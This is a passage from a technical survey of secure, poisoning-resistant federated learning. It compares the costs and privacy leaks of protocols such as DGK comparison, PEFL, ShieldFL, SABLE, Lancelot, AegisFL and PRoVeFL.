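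In the protocol described so far, the key holder would learn which remainder is smaller. To prevent this, the server randomly uses either +1 or −1 in the formula, with equal probability. With −1, a zero means that the key holder's number is larger, so the server reverses the encrypted answer. Equal numbers never produce a zero, so the parties break ties by appending a 1 to the key holder's number and a 0 to the server's.

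The comparison takes four messages, or two round trips. With the extra position for ties, it takes 2ℓ + 4 ciphertexts, which is 54 for 25-bit numbers. The server can run any number of comparisons in parallel without adding round trips. In an older protocol by Schoenmakers and Tuyls, which *Practical and Secure Solutions* reviews, the number of round trips grows with the number of bits.

### What a median would cost

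Nateghizad and colleagues ran 10,000 comparisons of 25-bit numbers with 2,048-bit keys in 93 seconds. A faster variant took 41.4 seconds. To rank the values of ten clients, the server has to compare 45 pairs for each parameter, or 45 million pairs for a million parameters. One round would take 116 hours with the standard version and 52 with the faster one. The parties would also exchange about 650 GB and still have to turn the ranks into a median. A hundred processor cores could reduce the time to between half an hour and just over an hour, but they would not reduce the traffic.

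These figures are rough. The faster variant replaces the count of differing bits with a weighted sum, which can be almost as large as the numbers themselves, but the encryption scheme that Nateghizad and colleagues describe can hold only slightly more than ℓ different values. A large sum could therefore wrap around to zero and give a wrong answer. A scheme that can hold more values would probably be slower. Such mistakes are easy to make. *Correction to "Improving the DGK comparison protocol"* (Veugen, 2018) repairs an earlier improvement that gave wrong results in some cases.

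*A Method for Securely Comparing Integers using Binary Trees* (Tueno, Janneck and Boehm, 2023) reports less favourable measurements. With a 3,072-bit *n*, the Paillier operations in one DGK comparison of encrypted inputs took about 600 milliseconds on a laptop. The paper's own protocol avoids Paillier and needs one round trip, but the server's part takes 45 milliseconds for 16-bit numbers. It also requires encrypting every bit separately, which would make clients' uploads much larger.

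*Lightweight secure integer comparison* (Veugen, 2022) presents a protocol that takes fewer modular multiplications than a single Paillier encryption. It compares numbers that the two parties know, so it could replace the step that compares 4 with 7. The server would still have to blind *z*, and the key holder to decrypt it.

Krum suits this arrangement better because it needs few comparisons. For ten clients and a million parameters, its 505 comparisons would take about five seconds. The 45 million squares would take much longer. At the speed Nateghizad and colleagues measured, the key holder would need about 55 hours to decrypt the blinded differences one by one. Packing 31 blinded numbers into each Paillier ciphertext, which they also tested, would reduce this to about 8 hours.

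### PEFL: the same random number used too often

PEFL, short for Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning, appeared in 2021 and avoids these costs by letting the key holder work on blinded updates directly. Clients encrypt their updates with the key holder's public key and send them to the server. The server and the key holder then carry out three steps:

1. **Median.** For each parameter, the server adds the same random number to every client's value. The key holder decrypts the values, finds their median and returns it in encrypted form, and the server subtracts the random number.
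2. **Correlation.** The server multiplies every entry of a client's update by one random factor and sends the result, together with the blinded median. The key holder computes the Pearson correlation between them, which is their cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean.
3. **Aggregation.** The server adds one random number to every entry of the client's update. The key holder weights the result according to the correlation. *Lancelot* (2024), a later system for robust aggregation, says that PEFL uses a logarithmic function to penalise poisoned updates.

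*Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"* (Schneider, Suresh and Yalame, 2024) showed that the key holder can work out every client's complete update from the correlation and aggregation steps. Suppose two entries of an update are 2 and 5. The server multiplies both by 3 in the correlation step and adds 20 to both in the aggregation step.

| | First entry | Second entry | Difference |
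|---|---|---|---|
| Client's update | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Key holder sees in correlation step | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Key holder sees in aggregation step | 22 | 25 | 3 |

Adding 20 to both entries does not change their difference, so the key holder learns that the original entries differ by 3. The multiplied entries, 6 and 15, differ by 9, so the factor must be 9 / 3 = 3. Dividing all the multiplied entries by 3 gives the original update. The key holder only has to read the messages it receives in the normal course of the protocol.

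The individual steps also leak information. After the median step, the key holder knows how far apart any two clients are on every parameter. If it is also a client, it can subtract its own value from its blinded value to get the random number, and then work out every other client's value. Schneider and colleagues point out that a semi-honest key holder is allowed to do this. In the correlation step, multiplication does not hide zeros, because zero times any factor is zero.

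PEFL can't fix this by using a different random number for each value, because its results would then be wrong. Suppose three clients send 1, 2 and 9, so the median is 2. If the server adds 100 to all of them, the key holder finds a median of 102, and subtracting 100 gives the right answer. If it adds 100, 50 and 70 instead, the key holder sees 101, 52 and 79, and the median, 79, comes from the client that sent 9. Separate factors distort the correlation in the same way. Multiplying the entries 2 and 5 by 10 and 1 gives 20 and 5, so an increase becomes a decrease.

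The key holder can find the median of the blinded values only because blinding preserves their order and the distances between them, so the key holder learns both. Avoiding this leak requires a protocol like DGK, which uses many ciphertexts.

Schneider and colleagues first published their attack in January 2023. By September 2024, PEFL had 206 citations. Schneider and colleagues list four later works that repeat PEFL's errors or adopt its constructions, and they released their comment again to make it better known.

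### ShieldFL and its repair

In ShieldFL (2022), a key centre splits a Paillier key between two servers, so they can only decrypt together. Clients scale their updates to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two updates is their inner product. As described earlier, the servers look for the update least similar to the previous global update and give less weight to updates that resemble this least similar one.

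To compute a similarity, the first server adds random numbers to the client's update and to the previous global update. It uses a different random number for each parameter but the same ones for both vectors. The second server completes the decryption, computes the inner product of the blinded vectors and returns it in encrypted form. The first server then removes the effect of the random numbers.

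In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) broke ShieldFL through this step. Suppose an entry is 3 in the client's update and 5 in the previous global update, and the random number added to both is 10. The second server sees 13 and 15 and can subtract them to get −2, the exact difference between the original entries. It learns this difference for every parameter and every client. All clients receive the global update, so if one client passes it to the second server, the server can compute every other client's update. Wu and colleagues also report that the later weighting step leaks in the same way and that the two leaks together allow full reconstruction.

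Their paper cites earlier work that found the same weakness in two other two-server schemes, PEFL and LSFL. Schneider and colleagues broke PEFL, and Wu, Zhang and Luo broke LSFL in 2024. LSFL splits updates into random shares instead of encrypting them, but it also compares many updates with one baseline.

Wu and colleagues say that ShieldFL, like PEFL, gives wrong results if it uses different random numbers for the two vectors. For ShieldFL, this appears to be a mistake, because their argument considers the similarity of the blinded vectors before the first server has removed the random numbers. The first server can also remove different random numbers from an inner product, as the example with *r* = 10 and *s* = 7 showed. The second server would then see unrelated random numbers, and the first server would need one more exponentiation per parameter. PEFL's median cannot be repaired this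 simply because it is not a sum of products.

Wu and colleagues propose a more extensive repair. They replace Paillier with CKKS, which also supports multiplication, and again split the key between the servers. The first server multiplies the two encrypted vectors itself, adds random numbers to the products and sends the results to the second server. The second server decrypts these blinded products, adds them up and returns the total. The first server then subtracts the random numbers. This takes two messages instead of four.

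The clients' weights also depend on a credit score that carries over from round to round. One rule excludes clients whose weights are suspiciously high and then raises their credit, so that they stand out more next time. But if the filter misses them in a later round, the higher credit gives them more influence.

The encryption also needs a closer look. Wu and colleagues compare a 56-bit modulus and polynomials of 2,048 coefficients with Paillier's 6,144-bit ciphertexts. But the key that enables multiplication uses a larger modulus, which requires larger polynomials for the same security. The servers also add only small errors when they decrypt, instead of the much larger smudging noise that researchers recommend for threshold decryption.

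### Shrinking updates before measuring them

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) reduces the number of encrypted operations instead. Each client adds a random mask *r* to its update *g* and sends *g* + *r* to the server. A second server has a Paillier key and can compute the masks because it shares a random seed with each client. It trains a reference update on a small trusted data set and weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to this reference, replacing negative similarities with zero. It also rescales every update to the length of the reference.

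The inner product with the reference needs no encryption. The server computes it for *g* + *r*, the second server computes it for *r*, and the difference is the inner product for *g*. The length of the update is harder, because it involves squares:

‖*g*‖² = ‖*g* + *r*‖² + ‖*r*‖² − 2(*g* + *r*) · *r*

The server knows *g* + *r* and the second server knows *r*, but neither can compute the last term alone. The second server therefore sends Paillier encryptions of the entries of *r*. The server multiplies each by the matching entry of *g* + *r* and adds the results. With *g* = 3 and *r* = 10, the second server receives 169 and an encryption of 130, and computes 169 + 100 − 260 = 9.

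This takes one exponentiation per client and parameter. To do fewer, the servers first shrink the vectors by random projection, in which each entry of the short vector is a random combination of all the entries of the long one. This roughly preserves Euclidean lengths. For example, the vector (3, 4) has squared length 25. Combining its entries with random signs gives 7 or −1, apart from the overall sign, whose squares, 49 and 1, average 25. The square of a single combination is a poor estimate of the squared length, but averaging the squares of many combinations makes it accurate.

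The number of combinations does not depend on the size of the model. To get the squared length within 20% with a probability of 99%, 331 are enough. Qin and colleagues used more:

- 2,700 for a model with 270,000 parameters
- 3,200 for one with 3.2 million
- 1,120 for one with 11.2 million

The servers use the short vectors only to measure length, so the final average keeps its full precision.

The table applies Qin and colleagues' formulas to the largest model, with ten clients per round and the key size from their experiments.

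| Scheme | Exponentiations by the servers during a round | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldFL | 2.0 billion | 89 GB |
| Masks, no compression | 112 million | 15 GB |
| Masks and compression | 11,210 | 0.7 GB |

In the experiments, compression reduced computing time by a factor of 25 to 35 and traffic between the servers by a factor of about 17. Computing time fell much less than the number of exponentiations, which dropped by a factor of 10,000, probably because the projection itself takes time. Qin and colleagues call the computation for the projection negligible, but it takes 12.5 billion ordinary multiplications per client for the largest model. At the speed they report for one multiplication, that is about ten minutes, compared with a few seconds for the remaining encrypted operations. They suggest using a graphics processor for the projection.

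The absolute times would also be longer in a secure system, because the experiments used a 512-bit Paillier *n*, and 128-bit security needs 3,072 bits.

Qin and colleagues tested the defence on three image data sets with up to 40% Byzantine clients, who reversed their updates, trained on false labels or used attacks designed to evade robust rules. Only their scheme and FLTrust, the unencrypted method it is based on, stayed stable under every attack. Shrinking the vectors even ten-thousandfold did not noticeably lower accuracy. But the second server needs trusted data, which may be hard to find when each hospital treats different kinds of patients.

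The second server learns slightly more than an update's length and its similarity to the reference, which is all that Qin and colleagues say it learns. In the example, it decrypts 130, subtracts 10 × 10 and gets 30, the product of the update and the mask. For a real update, this is one equation with more than a thousand unknowns, so it reveals little in a single round. But the security proof does not account for this leak, and the server could easily prevent it by combining 169 and the encrypted 130 into an encryption of 169 − 260 = −91 before sending anything. The second server would then add 100 and get the same 9.

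### What blinding cannot prevent

Blinding has to hide every intermediate value and the relations between those values. PEFL and ShieldFL added random numbers to everything they sent, but the key holder could cancel these by combining two messages. A designer can check for this flaw by asking whether someone who knew only the permitted results could convincingly imitate all the messages together. This is easy for blinded multiplication, because the messages to the key holder are independent random numbers.

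Even perfect blinding protects only against semi-honest parties. A malicious key holder can return an encryption of any number, and the server cannot tell whether it is correct. A malicious server can also misuse the key holder's help. For example, in the repaired version of ShieldFL, the first server could multiply a client's encrypted update by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, blind the result and submit it as if it were a similarity. The second server would see only random numbers, and its answer would let the first server read one parameter of the client's update.

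The proof in the 2025 version by Wu and colleagues covers only semi-honest servers. They nevertheless state that updates stay private if one server is malicious, although they concede that the result may then be wrong. The abstract of the journal version, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme With Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the scheme guarantees security even with one malicious server.

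All these designs fail if the server and the key holder collude, because together they can decrypt every update. In Qin and colleagues' scheme, the two servers would only have to subtract the masks.

ShieldFL is weaker still, because the first server and any single client together hold the whole key. The key centre splits the key again for every client and gives one part to the client and the other to the first server, so that each client can decrypt the new global update. Wu and colleagues keep this arrangement in their repair of ShieldFL. Ten hospitals that adopted it would have to trust that none of them ever colludes with the first server or has its part of the key stolen.

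## Robust aggregation with encryption that also multiplies

Lattice schemes such as BFV and CKKS let the server multiply encrypted numbers without help from the key holder. In principle, the server can then compute a robust rule by itself, since addition and multiplication are enough to compare numbers within a limited range. But each comparison takes a long chain of multiplications. Of the four systems described here, only SABLE keeps its comparisons encrypted. Lancelot, AegisFL and PRoVeFL do the arithmetic on ciphertexts but decrypt intermediate results to compare them.

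### Multiplying two ciphertexts

The toy lattice scheme can show how this works, but it needs a larger modulus, say 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, because products are much larger than sums. The secret key is still 7 and the scale factor is still 50.

| | Message | *a* | Error | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 4 | 321 | +3 | 997,956 |
| Another client | 9 | 118 | −2 | 999,622 |

Decrypting a ciphertext means computing *b* + *s* · *a*, where *s* is the secret key. This gives 203 for one client and 448 for the other, and the server wants an encryption of their product. Multiplying out the brackets gives

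(*b*₁ + *s* · *a*₁)(*b*₂ + *s* · *a*₂) = *b*₁*b*₂ + *s* · (*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁) + *s*² · *a*₁*a*₂

The server doesn't know *s*, but it can compute the three coefficients 772,632, 637,470 and 37,878, which form the new ciphertext. The key holder computes 772,632 + 7 × 637,470 + 49 × 37,878, which is 90,944 modulo 1,000,000. Multiplying the ciphertexts also multiplied their scale factors, so the key holder divides by 50² = 2,500 and gets 36.4, compared with the true answer of 36.

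Each further multiplication would add more parts to the ciphertext, but relinearization shortens it to two parts again. For this step, the key holder publishes an evaluation key, an encryption of *s*². The server can read the ciphertext's third part, 37,878, so it multiplies the encrypted *s*² by that number, as it would by any known weight, and adds the result to the other two parts. This would also multiply the error in the evaluation key by 37,878. Real schemes therefore encrypt *s*² with a larger modulus and scale the result down afterwards, which makes the error small again.

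### Depth and bootstrapping

After a multiplication, CKKS divides the ciphertext by the scale factor. In the example, this turns 90,944 into about 1,819, which is 50 × 36 plus an error of 19. The original errors were 3 and 2. The modulus also shrinks, from 1,000,000 to 20,000, which is too small for another such multiplication. Multiplying by an encryption of 4 would give about 2,500 × 144 = 360,000 and wrap around.

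To multiply several times in a row, the server therefore has to start with a modulus large enough for all the multiplications, so designers fix the multiplicative depth in advance and choose the modulus to match. A larger modulus requires longer polynomials for the same security, so a deeper computation slows every operation, including additions. BFV handles the scale factor differently but also supports only a fixed number of successive multiplications.

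Bootstrapping removes this limit. The server runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a fresh ciphertext of the same message with a smaller error. It can then keep computing indefinitely, but bootstrapping is slow. Choffrut and colleagues considered TFHE, a scheme built around bootstrapping, and rejected it for large models because it cannot pack many numbers into one ciphertext and typically handles only 16 different values. All four systems avoid bootstrapping by keeping the depth low.

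### SABLE: a trimmed mean under encryption

SABLE, the system by Choffrut and colleagues, computes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean with BGV, a close relative of BFV. All clients share one key pair. In each training step, every client computes a gradient and adds it to a running average of its earlier gradients, which varies less than a single gradient. The client then clips and rounds this average, encrypts it and sends it to the server.

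The server has to compare every pair of clients on every parameter. A single polynomial for comparing 8-bit numbers would have degree 510, as shown earlier, so SABLE splits numbers into digits. In base 7, for instance, 100 is 202 and 110 is 215. A number is smaller than another if it has a smaller digit in some position and all the higher digits are equal:

| Digit | 100 | 110 | Smaller? | Higher digits all equal? | Product |
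|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1, so 100 is smaller than 110. All entries in the last three columns are encrypted, and the server computes them with polynomials of degree 14. The complete comparison takes about six successive multiplications, instead of nine for the single polynomial.

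From here, the server ranks and selects the values as described earlier. Suppose five clients send the codes 5, 7, 7, 8 and 15, and the rule should tolerate one Byzantine client:

| Code | Rank | Keep? | Code × keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the clients breaks the tie between the two 7s. The last column adds up to an encrypted 22, which the clients decrypt and divide by 3. To compute a median instead, the server keeps only the middle rank, which takes the same time.

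The codes stay in digits throughout, and the sum of the digits must not wrap around. Earlier methods for sorting encrypted numbers used digits too large to add several of them afterwards without wrapping around. With base 7 and digits stored modulo 131, the server can add 21 values, because each digit is at most 6 and 21 × 6 = 126 is below 131. The smaller digits also cut the time to sort four 8-bit values from 5.6 to 3.8 milliseconds per parameter.

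The trimmed mean suits packing well because one comparison of two ciphertexts compares thousands of parameters at once, so the number of comparisons matters much less than it does with Paillier. Krum needs far fewer comparisons, but each involves a single number and leaves most of a ciphertext unused. After Krum selects an update, the server would also have to extract it without knowing which client sent it. Choffrut and colleagues estimate that with TFHE this would limit Krum to models of about 1,000 parameters.

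### What SABLE costs

These are the times for one aggregation:

| Parameters | Clients | Bits per value | One core | 16 cores | 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79,510 | 15 | 2 | 17.34 min | 1.24 min | 1.24 min |
| 431,080 | 15 | 3 | 145.13 min | 9.68 min | 3.87 min |
| 712,854 | 9 | 4 | 125.16 min | 8.07 min | 2.02 min |

The smallest model fills about 14 ciphertexts, so using more than 14 cores does not help. The times for several cores are probably calculated rather than measured. The only test machine that Choffrut and colleagues name has 14 cores, and each time in the table equals the time for one ciphertext multiplied by the number of ciphertexts per core.

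Training takes many aggregations because SABLE aggregates after every gradient step instead of letting clients take several steps locally first. The largest model needed 2,000 steps. At 2.02 minutes per aggregation on 64 cores, the server would spend 67 hours on aggregation. With one core, it would spend about 174 days.

Choffrut and colleagues give the traffic per client and step as 5, 27 and 88 kilobytes. This can't be right, since 79,510 two-bit numbers take up 20 kilobytes even unencrypted. The unit is probably megabytes, which would mean 63 to 123 bytes per parameter. The most compact design for encrypted averaging described earlier needs about 5 bytes per parameter and keeps more than 20 bits of precision.

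SABLE's precision is very low. With 2 bits, each entry of an update becomes −1, 0 or 1, and with 4 bits it becomes a whole number from −7 to 7. On three standard image data sets, under four kinds of attack, SABLE still matched the accuracy of the same aggregation rule without encryption. The encrypted version did better on CIFAR-10 when some clients trained on false labels. Choffrut and colleagues suspect that rounding brings honest updates closer together and leaves attackers fewer values to choose from. It is an open question whether such coarse updates would be enough to train a large medical model.

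The server can save time by aggregating only a random sample of 2*f* + 1 clients, where *f* is the number of Byzantine clients to tolerate. Even if all *f* are in the sample, honest clients have a majority. With 15 clients and *f* = 3, this reduced the one-core time for the smallest model from 17.34 to 2.61 minutes. Accuracy in the experiments hardly changed, but the best possible worst-case guarantee is much weaker. By the bound given earlier, no rule can have a robustness coefficient below *f*/(*K* − 2*f*). For *f* = 3, this bound is 1/3 with all 15 clients and 3 with a sample of seven.

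### Collusion and invalid digits in SABLE

The server learns nothing about the updates, not even their ranks, and the clients learn only the result. But the clients share a key, so this protection fails if even one of them colludes with the server. Choffrut and colleagues assume that none does.

They also assume that Byzantine clients encrypt correctly. These clients may choose any update, but they have to clip it, round it and split it into valid digits, steps that a real attacker could ignore. The comparison polynomials give the right answer only for differences in the expected range. For example, *x*(*x* − 1)/2, the earlier test for differences from −1 to 1, gives 10 for *x* = 5. An invalid digit would therefore produce encrypted results other than 0 and 1, corrupting the ranks of the honest clients and then the sum. A single client could ruin every round this way without being identified.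 The trimmed mean's guarantee holds only if something else forces clients to send valid digits.

### Lancelot: a key centre that sorts the distances

*Lancelot* avoids encrypted comparisons by leaving them to a trusted key centre, which generates a CKKS key pair and keeps the secret key. An aggregation with Krum goes as follows:

1. The clients encrypt their models with the public key and send them to the server.
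2. The server computes the squared distance between each pair of encrypted models and sends the encrypted distances to the key centre.
3. The key centre decrypts the distances, computes the scores and picks the winner. It returns an encrypted mask, with a 1 for the selected client and a 0 for each of the others.
4. The server multiplies each model by its entry in the mask and adds the results, which leaves an encryption of the selected model.
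5. The key centre decrypts this model and sends it to all clients.

The server never learns which client was selected. The encryption parameters allow a multiplicative depth of only 3, which is enough because the main multiplications are one for the squares and one for the mask. The mask also lets the server extract the selected client's update, because one encrypted 0 or 1 multiplies thousands of model parameters at once.

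The table shows the computing time per epoch for ResNet-34, an image model with 21.3 million parameters:

| Rule | Clients | Unencrypted | OpenFHE library | *Lancelot* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 30 s | 11,560 s | 548 s |
| MultiKrum | 50 | 41 s | 334,631 s | 14,185 s |
| "Median" | 100 | 81 s | 952,216 s | 44,624 s |

With ten clients, the system is 21 times faster than the version based on OpenFHE but 18 times slower than Krum without encryption. With 100 clients, an epoch takes more than twelve hours because the number of client pairs grows quadratically.

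Almost all of the speed-up comes from running the calculation on graphics processors, which reduced the time for Krum from 11,560 to 560 seconds. Two changes to the algorithm saved another 12 seconds. The more useful one is lazy relinearization, in which the server adds up the three-part ciphertexts of many products and relinearizes the sum once, instead of relinearizing every product. This made the affected step nearly four times faster, but that step had taken only 16 seconds. The 2025 version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its code, in Siyang Jiang's repository *Towards Compute Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning within Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, requires a graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory.

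The "median" in the table ranks clients by distance and selects whole updates from the middle of the ranking, rather than taking the median of each coordinate. If most clients are honest, the coordinate-wise median lies within the range of the honest values. Selecting whole updates does not guarantee this, because an attacker in the middle of the ranking gets its complete update into the model. Proofs about the coordinate-wise median therefore don't apply, and the times in the table don't measure how long computing it would take.

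### What the key centre sees

The 2024 paper on *Lancelot* claims "zero information leakage", which is roughly true for the server, but the key centre sees the distance between every pair of clients in every round. If the clients are hospitals, the key centre learns which of them have similar patients and which one stands out. It cannot compute the updates from the distances alone, but Choffrut and colleagues call the same leak in two other systems a significant privacy breach.

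The key centre also decrypts the final model. Under Krum, that model is a single client's model rather than an average, and all the other clients receive it too. They can then run the attacks on individual updates that encryption was supposed to prevent. The paper reports that two inversion attacks mostly failed to recover images, but these attacks date from 2019 and 2020 and ran for only 100 iterations. MultiKrum is safer in this respect because it releases an average of several models.

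If "trusted" means that the key centre may know everything, there is no leak, but the hospitals could then send it their updates directly and it could apply any robust rule in seconds. The encryption is useful mainly if the key centre is reliable but has little computing power, or if the hospitals are willing to show it distances but not updates. In the second case, the key centre must never collude with the server.

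Li and Micciancio's attack on CKKS is a further risk. If a client passes the decrypted model to the server, the server may be able to compute the secret key. The key centre could prevent this by adding enough noise to the model before releasing it.

### AegisFL: an inner product from one multiplication

Many robust rules depend on lengths and inner products. Packing makes these harder to compute because the products of matching entries end up in different positions of the same ciphertext. In ordinary CKKS, the server sums them by repeatedly rotating the ciphertext, which shifts all its numbers along, and adding the rotated copy to the unrotated one. For 8,192 numbers, this takes 13 rotations, each requiring about as much computation as a relinearization.

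In AegisFL, Chen and colleagues use a packing method that needs no rotations. Each client encodes its update in two ways. One polynomial has the entries as its coefficients in the usual order, and the other has them in reverse order with a minus sign:

*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*_{N−1}*x*^{N−1} and −(*b*₀*x*ᴺ + *b*₁*x*^{N−1} + … + *b*_{N−1}*x*)

If the server multiplies these, the product of *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* appears in a term with *x*ᴺ. In BFV and CKKS, *x*ᴺ equals −1, so this term becomes the constant *aᵢbᵢ*. The constant term of the result is therefore the sum of the products of matching entries, which is the inner product.

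For the vectors (3, 4) and (1, 2), with *N* = 2, the polynomials are 3 + 4*x* and −(*x*² + 2*x*), which equals 1 − 2*x* because *x*² = −1. Their product is 3 − 2*x* − 8*x*², or 11 − 2*x*, and its constant term is the inner product, 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11.

If both polynomials encode the same update, the constant term of their product is the update's squared length. For a model with 101,770 parameters, the new packing reduced the time for an inner product from 797 to 34 milliseconds on a desktop computer. Each client must upload its update twice, but ordinary CKKS packing uses only half the available positions, so the traffic is almost the same, at about 10 MB per round.

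A malicious client can put different updates in the two encodings. For example, it could encode 100 times its update in the usual order and a hundredth of it in reverse order. The factors cancel in the squared length, which looks normal, but the server uses the first encoding for the new model. To prevent this, the server computes the inner product of a random vector with each encoding. If the encodings contain different updates, the two results almost certainly differ, and the server excludes the client.

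A second server, not the first, has the secret key and decrypts only the constant terms. The servers use these to obtain each update's length, its mean and its inner product with the previous global model. The first server calculates a score for each client from these unencrypted values and multiplies the client's encrypted update by it. The clients receive the final model encrypted under a different key, so neither server can read it.

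Because the scores are not encrypted, the servers can switch between rules that use lengths and similarities without changing the cryptography. They cannot compute each parameter's median or trimmed mean, which Chen and colleagues describe as an open problem for CKKS.

Limited depth also restricts the rules. FLAME moves a client's model closer to the previous global model if it is too far away. In AegisFL, that global model comes from the last round's encrypted calculations, so using it again would add to the depth every round. Chen and colleagues therefore shrink the client's model itself, which gives a different result. If the global model is 10, the client's model is 16 and the limit on the distance is 2, FLAME moves the client's model to 12. The new formula multiplies 16 by 2/6 and gets 5.33, which is on the other side of the global model and still too far away. The modified rule did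 well in their experiments, but FLAME's justification does not apply to it.

The tests used 30 clients, up to 12 of them malicious, and models of about 100,000 parameters or fewer. The design assumes that all clients are honest in the first round, because later rounds compare each client with the previous global model. An attacker present from the start could corrupt that reference.

### What the two servers learn

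Chen and colleagues argue that a few numbers per client reveal little about an update with thousands of entries. This is reasonable for a single round, and the two servers see less than the key centre in *Lancelot* does under Krum. But an attacker can use a length or an inner product to check a guess, so the argument does not prove privacy.

The greater danger is that the first server could recover the secret key. It has the ciphertexts and receives approximate decryptions of their constant terms. If the second server returns these unrounded, each one gives a linear equation in the key's 8,192 coefficients. With 30 clients, the first server gets 92 equations per round, so after about 90 rounds it could solve for the key and decrypt every update it has stored. The security argument relies on ordinary semantic security, which does not cover an attacker who sees decrypted results. To prevent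 the attack, the second server would have to add enough noise, or round the results coarsely enough, to hide the error.

### PRoVeFL: joint decryption with one random factor

In Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues' *PRoVEFL* (2026), two or more servers share a CKKS key and can decrypt only together. The design is meant to protect updates as long as one server is honest, even if the others are malicious and collude with clients. It is also meant to let an honest server check the others' calculations.

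At the start of a round, the servers jointly generate an encryption of a random number *r* that none of them knows. Each client multiplies this ciphertext by the entries of its update *u*, which gives encryptions of *r* · *u*, and sends each server a different part of the result. For Krum, the servers compute squared differences on the ciphertexts and jointly decrypt them to get *r*²(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*)² for every pair of clients. Since *r*² is the same for every pair, the order of the distances does not change. For the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt *r*(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*), whose sign shows which value is larger, and use the signs to sort the encrypted values. Sorting takes no ciphertext multiplications because the signs are not encrypted.

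The paper's abstract says that PRoVeFL is up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems with several servers. That comparison uses a simple limit on the size of the entries, not Krum or the trimmed mean. These take much longer. With two servers, 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, Krum took more than 100 seconds, and the encrypted part of the trimmed mean took 161. The communication with two servers was:

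| Clients | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 GB | 0.06 GB |
| 50 | 3.2 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 100 | 13 GB | 2.3 GB |

Checking Krum adds more work because a server has to evaluate a pairing for each parameter and each pair of clients. With 50 clients and 100,000 parameters split between two servers, each server would have to evaluate about 61 million pairings. Kasyap and colleagues state that the work of checking does not depend on the number of clients, but they overlook that the number of pairs grows with the number of clients.

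### Three ways to read the updates in PRoVeFL

As described, the system does not protect the updates, for three separate reasons.

To make the calculations verifiable, each client publishes *g*ᵘ for every entry *u* of its update, where *g* is a public number. Kasyap and colleagues argue that these commitments are safe because discrete logarithms are hard to find. But a small exponent is easy to find by search, which is how the key holder decrypts in exponential ElGamal. For 16-bit entries, an attacker with no secret key and no colluders would compute 65,536 powers once per round and look up every entry of every client's update. Adding a random mask to each commitment would prevent this attack, but the servers' checks would then have to account for the masks.

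The shared factor *r* causes a problem like the one in PEFL. Every difference is multiplied by the same unknown *r*, so the servers can see the relative sizes of the differences. Two clients who know their own updates can tell a malicious server the true difference between them, and the server can divide the multiplied difference by the true one to get *r*. Kasyap and colleagues noticed that a client and a server could recover *r* together, so they add noise to the decrypted values. But the noise has to be less than half the smallest difference to preserve the order, which is too little to hide *r*.

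Suppose *r* is 1,000,000 and the noise is below 5,000. For two colluding clients whose entries differ by 1, the server sees 1,003,000 and takes this as its estimate of *r*. For another pair of clients, it sees 201,000, divides by the estimate, and gets a difference of 0.2004, where the true difference is 0.2. If one client in this pair is colluding, the server also learns the honest client's entry.

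The remaining flaw is that the servers send out their decryption shares without smudging noise. After one decryption, malicious servers can work out the honest server's part of the key and then decrypt without it. This is the easiest of the three flaws to fix, although adding the noise would require a larger modulus and slow the system down.

### Precision, scale and trust

| System | Largest tests | Precision | Trust required | What someone sees besides the result |
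|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABLE | 712,854 parameters; 15 clients | 2 to 4 bits | No client colludes with the server | Nothing |
| *Lancelot* | 23.6 million parameters; 100 clients | 40-bit scale factor | The key centre does not collude with the server | All distances between clients |
| AegisFL | 101,770 parameters; 30 clients | 40-bit scale factor | A key centre, and two servers that do not collude | Lengths, means and inner products |
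| PRoVeFL | 818,000 parameters; 200 clients | Not reported | One honest server, but this is not enough as described | Differences between clients, times a secret factor |

Encrypted comparisons take a lot of computation, but perhaps less than the small models in SABLE's experiments suggest. With nine clients and 4-bit values, SABLE took about 10.5 milliseconds per parameter on one core. Krum with ten clients took 0.54 milliseconds per parameter with OpenFHE and 0.026 on a graphics processor. The rules and machines differ, so these times are only roughly comparable. At SABLE's speed, one aggregation of ResNet-34 would take 62 hours on one core, or about an hour on 64 cores. A graphics processor might speed this up greatly, since the server processes each ciphertext separately.

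The trust that SABLE requires is also easier to reduce than the leaks in the other systems, because the trimmed mean does not depend on who holds the key. Ten hospitals could replace the shared key with threshold decryption, so that a hospital colluding with the server could no longer read the others' updates. They would need smudging noise, a larger modulus and a jointly generated evaluation key, all of which would add to the running time. They would still need a way to make every client encrypt valid digits.

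## Having clients do and prove the nonlinear step

Each client has its own update unencrypted, so it can clip the update, measure it or compare it with a public number using very little computation. If clients do these steps before they encrypt, the server only has to add. But a Byzantine client can skip a step or lie about the result. Some designs make clients prove they did the steps, while others limit what clients can report so that a lie does little harm. In a third approach, the server compares sums over small groups of clients, so no client has to do anything nonlinear.

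### What a range proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A range proof is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between two limits. It could stop a client from overfilling its lane in a packed ciphertext, or from sending SABLE an invalid digit.

The client first commits to its number *w* by publishing *g*ʷ · *h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is random. The commitment hides *w* and stops the client from changing it later. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two committed numbers, as in exponential ElGamal.

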